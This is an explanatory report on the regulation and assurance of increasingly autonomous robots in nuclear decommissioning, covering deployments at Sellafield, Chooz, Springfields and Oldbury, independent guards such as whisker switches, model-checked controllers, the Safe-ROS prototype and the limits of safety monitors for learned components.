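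### A walking robot and a glovebox arm

The real deployments begin with almost no autonomy. Sellafield Ltd first tested Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, over three days in 2021. By 2023/24, it had sent a customised one into a highly radioactive area where people need full protective equipment. In 2025, operators controlled one from outside the site boundary, in an office with live video at a science park in Whitehaven. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* calls this off-site control an industry first.

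The operators chose where the robot went and what it inspected, and the robot kept itself upright. Moving the operators off the site added the risk that an intruder might take over the link or listen in. According to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield Ltd and AtkinsRéalis reach new robotics milestone*, a "highly secure virtual access network" dealt with this risk. Neither account describes a decision by ONR, or what the robot would do if the connection failed. A later trial at Sellafield, also operated remotely, gave the operator of a four-legged robot a sense of touch so that the robot could take swabs for contamination (WiredGov, *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*).

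Norwegian researchers had a harder time with the same model at the Halden research reactor. The site's operators wouldn't allow wireless data transfer, so the robot trailed a long network cable, which could itself have become a hazard. The researchers needed permission only from the site, because the deployment was for publicity and in an unimportant area. They told the Nuclear Energy Agency that they had no guidelines from the Norwegian regulator, and that safety and regulatory concerns were preventing them from using robots for real work.

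Sellafield's glovebox arm goes further in one respect, because it handles radioactive material. Engineers showed in 2023 that they could fit a commercial robot arm to an existing glovebox, and first used the arm in a radioactive glovebox in November 2024, according to Sellafield Ltd's *Nuclear gloveboxes*. The company announced this in July 2025. Operators controlled the arm remotely to move objects, take swabs, clean surfaces and scan for radiation, and they made all the decisions about the task.

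The main hazard was a breach of the containment. The glovebox itself and a sleeve around the arm guarded against this, and Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO* reports that the arm completed its tasks in two gloveboxes with the containment intact. That is encouraging, but two gloveboxes are too few to show how often a sleeve would tear over years of work on hundreds of them. Sellafield's head of robotics says that his teams work constantly with the regulators, but the company hasn't described what ONR asked for in this case. The three regulators' discussion paper also uses a glovebox robot as an illustration. It suggests that the risk of an AI damaging the containment may be negligible compared with the dose that workers are spared, provided the designers plan how to recover from a failure. The paper doesn't approve any particular robot.

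### Cutting up tanks and bolting down lids

Two more of the Nuclear Energy Agency's cases involve some automation. EDF, the French state-owned electricity company, used one robot arm to cut up tanks at Chooz and another to dismantle highly radioactive equipment at Creys-Malville, a closed reactor that was cooled by liquid sodium. Operators directed the whole job remotely at Chooz, while at Creys-Malville the arm moved into position automatically before an operator took over. At both sites, one person controlled the arm and another monitored the work.

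EDF didn't give either robot a safety function. It first disconnected the Chooz tanks from the rest of the plant, and it moved the Creys-Malville equipment to a separate cutting room, so that a bad cut could damage little else. Traces of sodium, which can catch fire in air, made that separation more important. EDF also studied how to recover from breakdowns and trained its operators on mock-ups. The French regulators favoured the robots throughout. When one needed a long repair, they encouraged EDF to wait and continue remotely rather than send people in to finish cutting by hand.

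At Sellafield, a robot arm takes the bolts and lids off large waste boxes and later puts them back. It repeats a path that engineers taught it, so it is automated but makes no real decisions. An operator starts each operation and confirms that the robot has completed it correctly. The safety case assigns no safety function to the robot, relying instead on the operator's confirmation and, to a small extent, on the bolt-tightening tool and a separate device that tests the tool. The cell's thick walls protect people from radiation and the moving arm. If the robot and the operator both missed a badly fastened lid, the immediate danger would be small, but the box might cause problems in storage years later.

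ONR took a close interest. The safety requirements changed halfway through the design because of a challenge ONR had made to another plant, and the project team then struggled to work out which part of the system each requirement applied to. Much of the discussion was about how many bolts a box needed and how tight they should be, which had little to do with the robot. The team also felt that people asked for more technical detail than they needed, some of it commercially sensitive. This account comes only from the team, which also recalls that the uncertainty cleared up quickly once it was talking to ONR regularly.

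The robot failed on some boxes. The team blames small variations in the boxes and lids, and says the robot did what its designers intended. This is probably true, but a robot following a fixed path can't adapt to a lid that fits badly.

### The laser at Springfields

Sellafield has hundreds of steel skips that held spent fuel under water for decades. Many are corroded and bent, so drawings don't show their true shape, and the shape changes again as they are cut. A laser can cut them, but its tip must stay about a centimetre from the surface, point straight at it and move at a steady speed. This is very difficult by remote control.

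In 2017, the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory and a team from the University of Birmingham tested a solution in a hot cell, a heavily shielded room for radioactive work, at the Springfields site in Lancashire. The work went as follows:

1. The robot arm moved a 3D camera to several positions, and the software combined the images into a model of the object.
2. A person clicked on two points, one for the start of the cut and one for the end.
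3. The software planned the laser's path across the surface, and the movements of every joint in the arm needed to follow that path without hitting anything.
4. The screen displayed the planned path on the object.
5. The arm swapped the camera for the laser and made the cut, while a person held down a switch that stopped the robot when released.

The operator decided what to cut and roughly where, and the software decided how. In 2017, the operator could see where the laser would go but not how the arm would move to get it there. The Nuclear Energy Agency also describes a virtual robot that performs the whole cut on screen for the operator to approve, but this came in a 2022 version, which the teams demonstrated on non-radioactive metal. In Adelard's terms, the arm's movement was therefore at the "limited control" level in 2017 and at the lower "advice" level in 2022, even though the later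 system was more advanced.

The main hazards were that the arm could hit the cell, the laser could cut the wrong thing, and smoke from the contaminated metal could clog the filters or start a fire. The cell's concrete walls were much stronger than the arm, so a collision couldn't break them. The laser was a harder problem because it could cut concrete to some extent. The designers reasoned that the laser would take a long time to get through such a thick wall, and that somebody would release the switch or press the emergency stop first. The laboratory also used interlocks, which cut the power automatically in unsafe conditions, and ran extra trials on the filters and the building's ventilation.

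The approval seems to have gone quickly. Rustam Stolkin, who led the Birmingham team and chaired the agency's expert group, says his team wrote the first version of the software in two months and the project met "surprisingly little" difficulty with regulation. But the laboratory's staff spoke to ONR for him, and he isn't sure how clearly ONR understood that the software planned the robot's movements itself. He suspects the case may have been an exception.

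For the collision hazard, this hardly matters. If the wall can stop the arm at full speed, ONR doesn't need to know how the arm's software plans a path. For the laser, it matters more, because that part of the argument assumed that a person would notice a mistake in time, and this depended on what the software showed them. (A later section deals with how well supervisors notice such things.)

### Sorting waste at Oldbury

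The most autonomous system in this group, Auto-SAS (Automated Sort and Segregate), doesn't exist yet. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) has announced the waste-sorting system for Oldbury and committed up to £9.5 million to it over four years. The demonstrator should start in early 2028, according to *Innovation in Nuclear Decommissioning Driving Britain's Clean Energy Future*, a PoliticsHome article sponsored by the NDA.

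Auto-SAS will start with fuel element debris, the metal parts that workers removed from spent fuel before sending the fuel to Sellafield. Today, people in full protective equipment sort this debris by reaching over thick walls with long-handled grippers, as described in Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste*. In the longer term, Auto-SAS is meant to identify, categorise and sort mixed waste that is harder for people to handle. The tender in the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Automated Sort and Segregate (Auto-SAS)* was for a platform that can sort autonomously. The published plans do not specify whether a person will approve each choice, review only the doubtful ones or just watch.

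The robot could drop something, raise dust or start a fire, and walls, ventilation and force limits can deal with most of these hazards, as they did at Springfields. They do not help if the robot puts an object in the wrong container, because the container is then sealed, mislabelled and sent out of the building, and nobody can see the mistake until someone measures it. The sorting function could be in region 2 or region 4 of the regulators' scheme, depending on whether a separate instrument checks every container before it leaves. If one does, a sorting error mostly causes delay. If the robot's own label decides where the waste goes, an error could send intermediate-level waste to a landfill. ONR and the Environment Agency will presumably want to know which arrangement NDA intends, but neither regulator has published a decision.

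### Were the robot's decisions ever credited?

None of the completed cases with a published safety claim relied on the autonomous software for safety. Work on the boxes at Sellafield relied on an operator and a shielded cell. EDF relied on isolation, procedures and training. At Springfields, the laboratory listed interlocks, containment, supervision, training, management controls and protective equipment. A participant at one of the expert group's meetings said that Sellafield had no safety-critical engineered system driven by software.

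Stolkin lists the software's ability to plan paths that avoid collisions among the safety features, and it probably made collisions less likely. But he also explains that the project got through regulation by treating the software as a "black box" inside a set of stronger protections, so the planner may have improved safety without the safety case depending on it.

An American case comes a little closer to an exception. In 2018, workers at the closed San Onofre power station in California misaligned a canister of spent fuel while lowering it into storage, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that lowering a canister could scratch it. The owner sent a crawling robot with a camera to examine eight loaded canisters, and used the measurements to argue that no scratch would be deeper than the engineering code allowed. The commission had an inspector present for seven of the eight examinations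 and checked the statistics itself. The safety argument relied on the robot's measurements but not on its decisions, and an inspector could compare the camera's recordings with the owner's account of them.

The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends this approach. A licensee that makes only a "modest claim" for the robot and relies on other layers of protection has less to prove, though the agency admits that this may prevent the licensee from using everything the robot can do. Regulators acted consistently with this advice in the agency's other cases. For example, an Italian company used a robot to strip the contaminated inner surface from a chimney at the Garigliano power station. The regulator attended the tests on a mock-up and asked for a second round of stripping, but made no specific comments about the robot.

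There are two reasons not to read too much into the pattern. The cases come largely from people who wanted to promote robots and had a finished project to describe, so a project that tried and failed to claim safety credit for its software would be unlikely to appear. Almost all of the cases also took place in a cell, a cutting room or some other enclosed space. It makes sense to start there, but cases that relied on a good enclosure provide little evidence about how to justify a robot that has to work without one.

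The licensee can use good walls to show that the risk is tolerable. But Adelard points out that if a system is safe whatever its AI does, it would also be safe if a random number generator replaced the AI. To show that the risk is ALARP, the licensee also has to explain why this robot is better than a simpler machine or a person with a remote control, which depends partly on the quality of the robot's decisions.

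### From a mock-up to a licence

The Nuclear Energy Agency also proposes a process for licensing complicated new robots, with a lighter version for simpler ones. Regulators and licensees first follow new technology and train their staff. The developer then compares options and tests a mock-up, while the regulator considers whether it needs new guidance and asks other industries' regulators what they have learned. The developer and regulator can talk informally at this stage because the regulator isn't judging an application yet, so giving advice doesn't compromise its independence.

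The next stage is an "active demonstrator", a trial with real radioactive material, a clear purpose and a time limit. The regulator has to make a formal decision at this stage. The regulator and the licensee then review the trial before the licensee applies to build the full-scale plant. The agency's main warning is that licensees often approach the regulator only after they have committed the money, when they have already made many of the choices that matter for safety.

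The process doesn't produce a general licence for a robot. The agency would like something closer to one, and suggests copying how the industry treats "smart devices", such as digital sensors with built-in software. A manufacturer or licensee justifies the device once for a stated range of uses, and anyone who uses it within that range has less to prove. This is plausible for a robot's motors and brakes, but it would be much harder for software that chooses its own actions, because the consequences of a choice depend on what is in the room.

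ONR has already tried the informal stage through its innovation hub's "sandbox", where companies, academics and regulators can discuss a possible use of AI before anyone applies for permission. David Smeatham, ONR's head of innovation, told the agency that the discussions have included AI that helps operate robots and could eventually lead to autonomous operation. He also said that the hub doesn't replace regulation and ONR will examine real proposals as closely as ever.

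According to ONR (2026), the latest round of discussions, whose participants included Sellafield Ltd and the company responsible for Oldbury, looked at two uses of machine learning to interpret images. In both, the AI learned from labelled examples to identify, categorise or flag what appeared in camera images. Its output is information or advice unless another machine acts on it, so the discussions have started near the bottom of Adelard's scale.

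### Moving up one level at a time

Starting at the bottom and working up is a popular idea. Adelard recommends developing and testing methods of assurance for levels up to limited control before tackling full autonomy. The Nuclear Energy Agency expects autonomy to arrive first as help for operators who still drive their robots. NDA calls Auto-SAS a "stepping-stone" to routine use of autonomous systems, according to World Nuclear News' *UK looks to robots to assist in waste management tasks*. None of them spells out the argument, but it seems to be roughly this:

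1. At a low level of autonomy, a person can catch the software's mistakes, so it is fairly safe to try it out.
2. If the software does well at that level, it will probably do well at the next.
3. If it doesn't, a single step up will add only a little harm.
4. A licensee should therefore raise the level one step at a time, whenever the record is good enough.

The first premise is reasonable if the person can catch the mistakes. The second is the weakest. The third depends on the job. Going from suggesting a photograph to taking it is a small step, but going from suggesting a cut to making it may not be, since nobody can undo a cut into a sealed container.

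But a good record at the advice level reflects the work of both the software and the operator. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 cuts, of which 20 are bad, and the operator rejects 18 of the bad ones. The record shows 2 bad cuts. If the licensee removes the approval step because of this record, it should expect 20 bad cuts in the next 1,000.

At higher levels of autonomy, the software also has to do different things. At Springfields, a person chose both ends of every cut, presumably sensibly, so the record of those cuts would contain little evidence of what the software would do if it had to choose the endpoints itself. Adelard makes the related point that people who have watched a system succeed on easy examples may trust it too much on hard ones.

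Long sequences make this worse. If 2% of the software's actions are bad and the errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of completing 50 actions without a bad one (0.98^50). At the advice level, the operator would correct most of the errors as they came up, but at full autonomy the software would have to continue from the situation its mistake created, which may be unlike anything in its tests.

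Finally, the software often changes between levels of autonomy. Adelard warns that even a small change to a machine-learning system's training data can alter its behaviour in unexpected places, and that test results apply only to the version tested. A licensee that retrains a robot to move it to a higher level therefore loses some of the evidence supporting that move.

Sellafield's walking robot shows how easily progress in deployment can be mistaken for progress in autonomy. Between 2021 and 2025, it went from a short trial to use in a highly radioactive area and then to control from outside the site. These careful steps produced useful evidence about the robot's reliability, sensors and communications. But a person was still steering it in 2025, so the deployments provide little evidence about whether it could choose its own route.

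The lower levels still provide useful evidence. Motors, cameras and recovery procedures work in much the same way whether a person or the software chooses the actions, so a licensee can learn a lot about them while a person is in charge. It can also correct much of the problem with the second premise by recording what the software would have done. In the example of the 1,000 cuts, the licensee needs to know about the 20 bad proposals, and it can count these as easily as the 2 bad cuts if it keeps the rejected plans.

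One argument for bolder steps is that the middle levels of autonomy could be the most dangerous. A worker who watches a robot get everything right for weeks may stop paying attention, leaving the licensee with neither an attentive operator nor a system designed to work without one. If so, it might be safer to go straight from remote operation to an unsupervised robot behind strong walls. This argument is good for hazards that walls can contain. The safety case for the collision hazard at Springfields never relied on the software's record, so it would have been just as strong if the software had also chosen the cuts.

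The step-by-step argument therefore matters most for decisions such as the sorting at Oldbury, where walls can't contain the effects of a mistake. There, NDA could begin by having the robot propose a container for each object and a worker choose one. The worker should choose before seeing the proposal, because it may otherwise influence the choice and make the two agree more often than they should. Someone would also have to measure a sample of the objects in a laboratory, including some on which the worker and the robot agreed, since both can be wrong about the same object.

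## Protection that does not depend on trusting the AI

In the deployments so far, thick walls did most of the protecting. A robot that works right beside something it could damage needs other protection, and the usual choice is a guard. This is a simple device, separate from the robot's control system, that acts before the harm occurs. The argument for relying on guards goes roughly like this:

1. The licensee knows every serious harm that the robot could do.
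2. A simple device can prevent each of them.
3. The device works independently of the AI.
4. When the device acts, it leaves the robot in a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm.
5. The licensee therefore doesn't have to trust the AI.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that, for AI systems in general, engineers should surround the AI with simpler systems and put as little trust as possible in the AI itself. They doubt that careful training and testing can make the AI trustworthy enough for serious risks, because nobody understands the inside of a learned model well enough to say how rarely it will fail, and testing alone can't show that a failure is very rare. They accept that many systems will need some of both approaches.

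One protection that does not depend on the AI is to keep people out of the room where the robot works. *Robotics Safety Philosophy* (Wallwork and Ross, 2019), a presentation from the Atomic Weapons Establishment, estimates the radiation doses from an accident in a glovebox full of nuclear material. A worker at the glovebox could receive 20 to 350 millisieverts from a release of radioactive dust, and about 11 million from an accidental chain reaction, which is far above a lethal dose. An operator in a separate control room would receive nothing from the dust and about 100 millisieverts from the chain reaction. The main protection is therefore to keep people out of the room while the robot arm is working, for example with interlocks. The arm's speed limits and force sensors count only as extra layers. People control this arm, but a locked door would protect workers from the dust equally well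 if software controlled the arm. The door is not enough protection from a chain reaction, because 100 millisieverts is five times the annual limit.

### A robot in a storage pond

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) applies the argument to a hypothetical robot, with comments from ONR and Sellafield Ltd. The robot floats on a spent fuel pond more than 10 metres deep and maps the contents without an operator. It uses a learned component to recognise objects in its camera images. With a better map, workers could go straight to the most important items and spend less time beside the pond.

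The robot could splash contaminated water over the edge, break down where nobody can reach it, or ignite hydrogen at the surface, but the safety case concentrates on a collision with the pond's wall or contents. *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments* (Anderson, 2022), a talk about the same robot, assumes the damage is a crack in the lining near the waterline, which lets out water from the top 5 centimetres. A low wall around the pond would contain this water. A nearby worker might receive up to 2 millisieverts and the public nothing.

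Method 1 prevents the collision with whiskers like a cat's:

1. Whiskers stick out all around the robot.
2. When one touches something, it presses a small switch.
3. The switch opens a relay, which cuts the power to the propellers.

This guard has no software, so engineers can test everything it does. It shares a power supply with the rest of the robot, but it stops the propellers if the power fails. Anderson published the full safety case online as a set of linked arguments, and *The guard is simple* adds that a robot going too fast would reach the wall before the guard could react. A second device therefore counts the turns of the propeller shaft and cuts the power above a set speed.

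Normally the AI steers the robot clear of the wall, so the whiskers do not touch it. In *Collision Method 1 Using an Engineered SSC*, Anderson's only claim about the AI is that it will need the guard no more than twice a year.

### How many collisions get through

The safety case contains placeholder numbers that show how the argument works. If the robot needs the guard twice a year and the guard fails 1 time in 10,000, then

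2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 collisions per year, or one every 5,000 years

The safety case allows the same number again for splashing. The guard has four sets of switches and relays, and any one set can stop the robot. Even so, Anderson concedes in *A combination of analyses has shown that the guard meets its reliability targets* that 1 in 10,000 would be difficult to achieve.

An invented example shows why. Suppose each switch fails 1 time in 100 and causes three false stops a year. If the four switches failed independently, all four would fail together 1 time in 100 million. But suppose 1 in 100 of each switch's failures has a cause that affects all four, such as sludge that jams all the whiskers. The guard then fails about 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 time in 10,000.

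| | One switch | Four switches, any of which stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year the robot needs the guard | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that the guard fails when needed | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Collisions | One every 50 years | One every 5,000 years |
| False stops a year | 3 | 12 |

If fetching a stalled robot gives a worker 0.02 millisieverts, the nine extra false stops add 0.18 millisieverts a year, while the extra switches prevent collisions that would have added an average of only 0.04. On these figures, the more reliable guard increases the worker's dose unless someone can pull the robot back from a distance. The licensee might still want four switches, because a leak has consequences beyond the worker's dose. Anderson and Dennis also point out that a guard that acts too often wears out, and that operators may start to ignore it or switch it off.

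The safety case puts the guard in Class 3. In ONR's crane example, Class 3 meant failing at least 1 time in 100, so a real licensee would have to explain why this guard is a hundred times better. Anderson suggests adding a short-range sonar that cuts the power when it detects an obstacle ahead. This should help more than a fifth switch, because sludge that jams the whiskers may not affect a sonar.

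The argument's conclusion is a little too strong, because the licensee still has to show that the AI does not make dangerous errors too often. If the software drove at the wall once an hour for 1,000 hours a year, even the guard with four switches would let through a collision every ten years on average.

With the guard, the licensee only has to show that the AI makes fewer than two mistakes a year. If mistakes occur at random and at a steady rate, a year and a half of operation without one is enough to show this with 95% confidence. Without the guard, the licensee would have to show that the AI hits the wall less than once in 5,000 years, which would take 15,000 years of testing by the same method.

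### A controller with verified rules

The whiskers can stop the robot but can't steer it away from the wall. Method 2 lets it swerve. The image-recognition software and a second sensor, such as an ultrasonic one, both check for obstacles, and the robot acts if either detects a likely collision ("one-out-of-two voting"). A controller built from written rules then chooses how to avoid the obstacle. If this takes too long, a timer can cut the power, as in Method 1.

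Because of the voting, Anderson and Dennis don't need to claim anything about the image recognition. If it misses a wall, the second sensor can still raise the alarm. If it detects a wall that isn't there, the robot swerves unnecessarily. With 30 false alarms a year from the images and 5 from the second sensor (also invented figures), the robot could make 35 unnecessary swerves a year. It could avoid most of them by swerving only when both detect a wall, but then it would hit the wall whenever either one missed it.

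Method 2 is less independent of the AI than Method 1. According to *The SIS, of which the SIF is part*, the robot has no second way of making decisions, so the safety case relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that the rules do what they should. Separate monitors run on different hardware, but they read the same sensors. In *Robot is adequately safe (tolerable and ALARP) to operate*, the placeholder for a failure of Method 2 is 3 in 10,000, three times the figure for Method 1.

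Anderson and Dennis were "reasonably certain" in 2023 that a licensee could use Method 1 immediately. They thought Method 2 was feasible only in the medium term because, although the methods existed, industrial tools did not. The available verification tools were academic software that depended on Java, whereas a safety system should ideally run on a language and an operating system designed for that purpose.

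The whiskers might still be necessary even with better tools. Anderson notes that ONR could see them as a practicable addition to Method 2 even for a dose below 2 millisieverts. The verified controller would then help mainly by reducing how often the robot needed its whiskers.

### Checking a rule in every state

The proof would come from model checking, a kind of formal verification in which a program works through every state that the controller can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. For example, take a robot with two rules, where the second overrides the first if they conflict:

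- If an obstacle is near, stop.
- If a new destination has arrived, go.

The model checker checks that the robot never drives on when an obstacle is near. There are eight possible states, depending on whether an obstacle is near, whether a new destination has arrived, and whether the robot is moving. In two of them, an obstacle is near and a new destination has just arrived, so the second rule takes precedence and the robot drives at the obstacle. The model checker finds this failure and lists the events that lead to it. The programmer changes the second rule to "if a new destination has arrived and no obstacle is near, go", and all eight states pass.

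Ordinary testing could easily miss this mistake. If an obstacle is near 1% of the time and a new destination arrives in one cycle out of 1,000, the two coincide about once in 100,000 cycles. But every extra true-or-false fact doubles the number of states, so 30 such facts give about a billion states. This is one reason model checking suits a short list of rules much better than a large neural network.

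Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues (2021) recommended this division of labour before anyone had worked out a safety case for it. Their white paper, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, is associated with the RAIN research programme on robotics and AI for nuclear sites. It advises developers never to connect a learned component directly to the motors, but to have a simpler "governor" check its output first. It also recommends formal methods for the components that matter most to safety, alongside simulation and physical tests, and keeping existing physical barriers when software first takes control of a robot. The white paper gives principles but no worked example, and Anderson and Dennis built on it.

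### Safe-ROS

The newest attempt is a working prototype described in *Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025). It uses a small four-wheeled inspection robot that runs on the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of software for robots. The navigation software plans a route and sends speed commands. A separate safety program monitors a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and triggers a stop if anything comes within 5 centimetres. An intermediate program then replaces every speed command with zero before it reaches the motors.

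The team model-checked the safety program against one property: whenever the program registers that the robot is too close to something, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. They used another tool to prove that the intermediate program blocks every movement during a stop and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. This second proof was for a model of the intermediate program, not the code that ran on the robot.

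In a simulated nuclear waste store, the safety program stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software, and the program still intervened several times after that. In a laboratory, the researchers moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. They don't report the number of trials, so the tests can't support a failure rate like the ones in the pond example. Simulation can still be good at finding bugs. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a study of another robot in which even a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs from a field test.

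The proof leaves several things open:

- Time. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that stopped after hitting the obstacle would satisfy the property. Suppose a robot travels at 0.3 metres per second, takes a tenth of a second to react and slows down by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 7.5 centimetres to stop, which is more than the 5 it has.
- The motors. The safety program records that the robot has stopped as soon as it has sent the order, without checking the wheels. If the message got lost, the proof would still hold and the robot would still be moving.
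- The sensor. The navigation software and the safety program use the same lidar and the same computer, so a dirty lens could blind both. The team shared them for convenience, and the design allows for separate ones.
- The surroundings. The software flattens the lidar's three-dimensional readings into a two-dimensional scan. A hole in the floor or an overhanging pipe could be missing from it.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers the safety program's internal decisions but not errors of perception, delays or faulty motors. They admit that a hardware cut-off could do the same job, and hope to add behaviour that a cut-off can't provide, such as driving back to the door.

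### Knowing the harms and having a device for each

Adelard doubts that a licensee can claim to have found every hazard. Engineers usually look for hazards by asking how each component could fail, and nobody can list all the ways a learned component could fail.

One approach is to start the safety analysis from the place where the robot works. A small robot on a pond can hit things, splash, catch fire, sink or get stuck, but it can't do anything that its motors and battery don't allow, whatever its software commands. Anderson and Dennis make the related point that nuclear environments are generally well constrained. This approach works well for a weak robot in a simple room, but much less well for a strong arm that can pick up tools, because the possible effects on its surroundings quickly become too many to list.

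There are also harms that no simple device can prevent. The pond robot's map could leave out a fuel rod, an error no whisker can detect, and a worker might rely on the map months later. At Oldbury, a device that stopped the robot from putting an object in the wrong container would have to identify the object, which is what the AI is there to do. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same difficulty in self-driving cars, where a guard that prevents collisions has to recognise other vehicles and probably needs AI to do it. They suggest putting a simpler or different guard around that guard, and so on, until the outermost one is conventional. At Oldbury, the outermost guard could be the separate check on each full container. A radiation detector would detect a container that was too radioactive for its route, though perhaps not one with the wrong chemical contents.

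### Independence in the wiring and in the failures

A guard can have its own sensor, computer and power supply and still fail when the AI does. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of the field, traditional monitors check a robot's decisions but often rely on its picture of the surroundings without checking it. If that picture is missing a wall, the monitor won't flag a decision to drive into it.

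There is also a less obvious problem. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a self-driving vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that further training could make the controller safer and the vehicle more dangerous. This sounds impossible, but some invented figures show how it can happen:

- Before the training, the controller gets into 100 dangerous situations. The monitor catches 95 of them, which leaves 5 crashes.
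- After the training, it gets into only 40. The monitor catches 32, which leaves 8 crashes.

The training has removed mistakes that the monitor would have caught and added a few that it can't catch. A licensee that updates a robot's software therefore has to retest the monitor with the new version, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

The whiskers are less exposed to this than most monitors because they respond to contact, whatever mistake led to it. They would still be vulnerable if the new software approached walls faster, which is another reason for the separate speed limit.

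### Three claims, three monitors and two regions

Adelard treats guards as one of three ways to justify an AI that will sometimes fail. For a given hazard, the licensee can claim that the failure is tolerable, that something else will catch it, or that the AI prevents more harm than it causes. A single robot may need all three. For the pond robot, they might be:

- Tolerable: the robot can bump into the old fuel skips without creating a safety concern.
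- Caught: the whiskers stop it before it damages the wall.
- Outweighed: it might add to the waste if it breaks down, but its map shortens the time that people spend beside the pond.

In his talk, Anderson observes that the robot might be too light and slow to damage the pond, which would make a collision tolerable and the whiskers unnecessary. The claim that the benefit outweighs the harm requires the most trust in the AI, because the licensee has to estimate how often the AI will fail with no safeguard to stop it. Adelard adds that this claim probably won't succeed if a failure, or the work of recovering from it, is far more dangerous than the job the robot took over.

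Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for failures that must be caught. An environment monitor checks that the AI can handle the current conditions. This is easy for temperature but hard for something like "good enough lighting for this image", and Adelard advises against relying heavily on software meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. Installing more lights may be simpler. A health monitor looks for signs of problems inside the AI, such as a low confidence score. It is the least independent of the three because that score usually comes from the AI itself, and Adelard warns against treating the score as a probability. A behaviour monitor checks what the AI is doing or about to do against fixed limits on things like speed, force and position. Ordinary hardware or software can often do this, so this monitor is usually the easiest to justify.

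The operating envelope, which is the range in which the licensee allows the robot to work, has to lie within both a safe region, where the robot does no harm, and an effective region, where tests have shown that the AI does its job well. Suppose a robot arm can hold objects of up to 8 kilograms without dropping them, and its software is good at picking up objects weighing 1 to 10 kilograms. The envelope then has to lie between 1 and 8 kilograms. The arm would pick up a 9-kilogram object neatly but might then drop it, and it would fumble a half-kilogram object without doing any harm.

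A real robot has to deal with shape, light, surface and much else besides weight. The effective region can also have holes. A learned component that handles 3-kilogram and 5-kilogram objects well may fail on one that weighs 4. The envelope can't exclude a hole that nobody has found, so the licensee should make sure the whole envelope is safe even where the AI turns out to be ineffective.

### The price of tighter limits

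It's always possible to make a robot safer by letting it do less. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, a monitor so strict that it raises a warning about every input, which makes the system safe but useless. To account for this trade-off, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much danger the monitor removes, how much remains, and how much the monitor reduces the system's performance.

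Widening the margin can quickly put much of the pond out of the robot's reach. Suppose the pond is 20 metres by 10. If the licensee programs the robot to stay half a metre from the walls, it can't reach about 15% of the surface. If the margin is 2 metres, it can't reach 52%.

A second drawback is specific to AI. A learned component is worth using because it can deal with objects and situations that nobody wrote rules for. If the licensee allows only inputs on which it has tested the AI, the robot will be easy to monitor but will lose most of this advantage, and a simpler machine might do the job equally well.

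Checking the AI's answers can reduce this drawback when an answer is easier to check than to find. Adelard suggests letting the AI plan freely, then testing the plan on a digital twin, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, before anything moves. The AI can then produce many bad plans, as long as the check rejects them. This works best when the twin is accurate and the robot has time to wait. In a building with poor records, the twin will often be wrong where the danger is greatest.

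### When stopping is not safe

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt. Most guards for robots also work by stopping the machine. However, the argument at the start of this section depends on the robot having a state it can safely stay in, and stopping doesn't always put it in one.

Suppose that a robot arm is lifting a canister of waste when a guard cuts its power. If the gripper needs power to stay closed, it drops the canister. If a spring holds the gripper shut, the canister hangs in the air until someone finds a way to lower it, which is better unless the canister is leaking. A mobile robot that stops in the only doorway can keep out both people and other robots, including any that could rescue it. (Robots have got stuck at Fukushima, as a later section describes.)

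Where a robot stops can affect people's safety. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store and has three modes: patrol, caution and emergency. In an emergency, it halts where it is and waits for someone to retrieve it. If it stops near a radiation hot spot, the person who retrieves it receives the dose that the robot was supposed to spare them.

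Some of the remedies are simple. At Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, a remotely operated robot called Vega had a lanyard attached while it surveyed a ventilation channel, so that workers could pull it out. Anderson reports that the robot's safety case required protection against losing it but not against collisions. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest a software boundary a little way inside each physical barrier, so that the robot stops before it gets stuck. They also recommend keeping remote control as a backup, though the radio link then becomes part of the safety case. In *Design and implementation of the Collision Avoidance guard is adequate*, Anderson notes that the requirements for a guard should include how to recover after it has acted.

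A robot that could lower its load or drive back to the door would be better still, but it would have to locate the floor or the door. That requires more sensors and software, which add ways for the protection to fail. A simple guard is easy to trust because it does not have to choose where the robot or its load stops, so a licensee that wants a safer stopping place has to give up some of that simplicity.

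A licensee can get part of the benefit by using both a verified program that first tries to bring the robot back and a timer that cuts the power if the retreat takes too long. If the retreat works 95% of the time, fewer than one of the 12 false stops a year in the pond example would leave the robot stranded. The whiskers still have to be able to cut the power during the retreat, because otherwise a fault in the retreat program could drive the robot into the wall.

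## Evidence for components that learn from data

A switch can detect that a robot has touched a wall but not that it has put a piece of waste in the wrong container, so the licensee needs to know how often the software makes that kind of mistake. The software that identifies objects is usually a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. To make one that finds steel springs in a heap of waste, developers collect thousands of pictures in which people have marked the springs. A training program then adjusts millions of numbers inside the component until its answers mostly match the marks.

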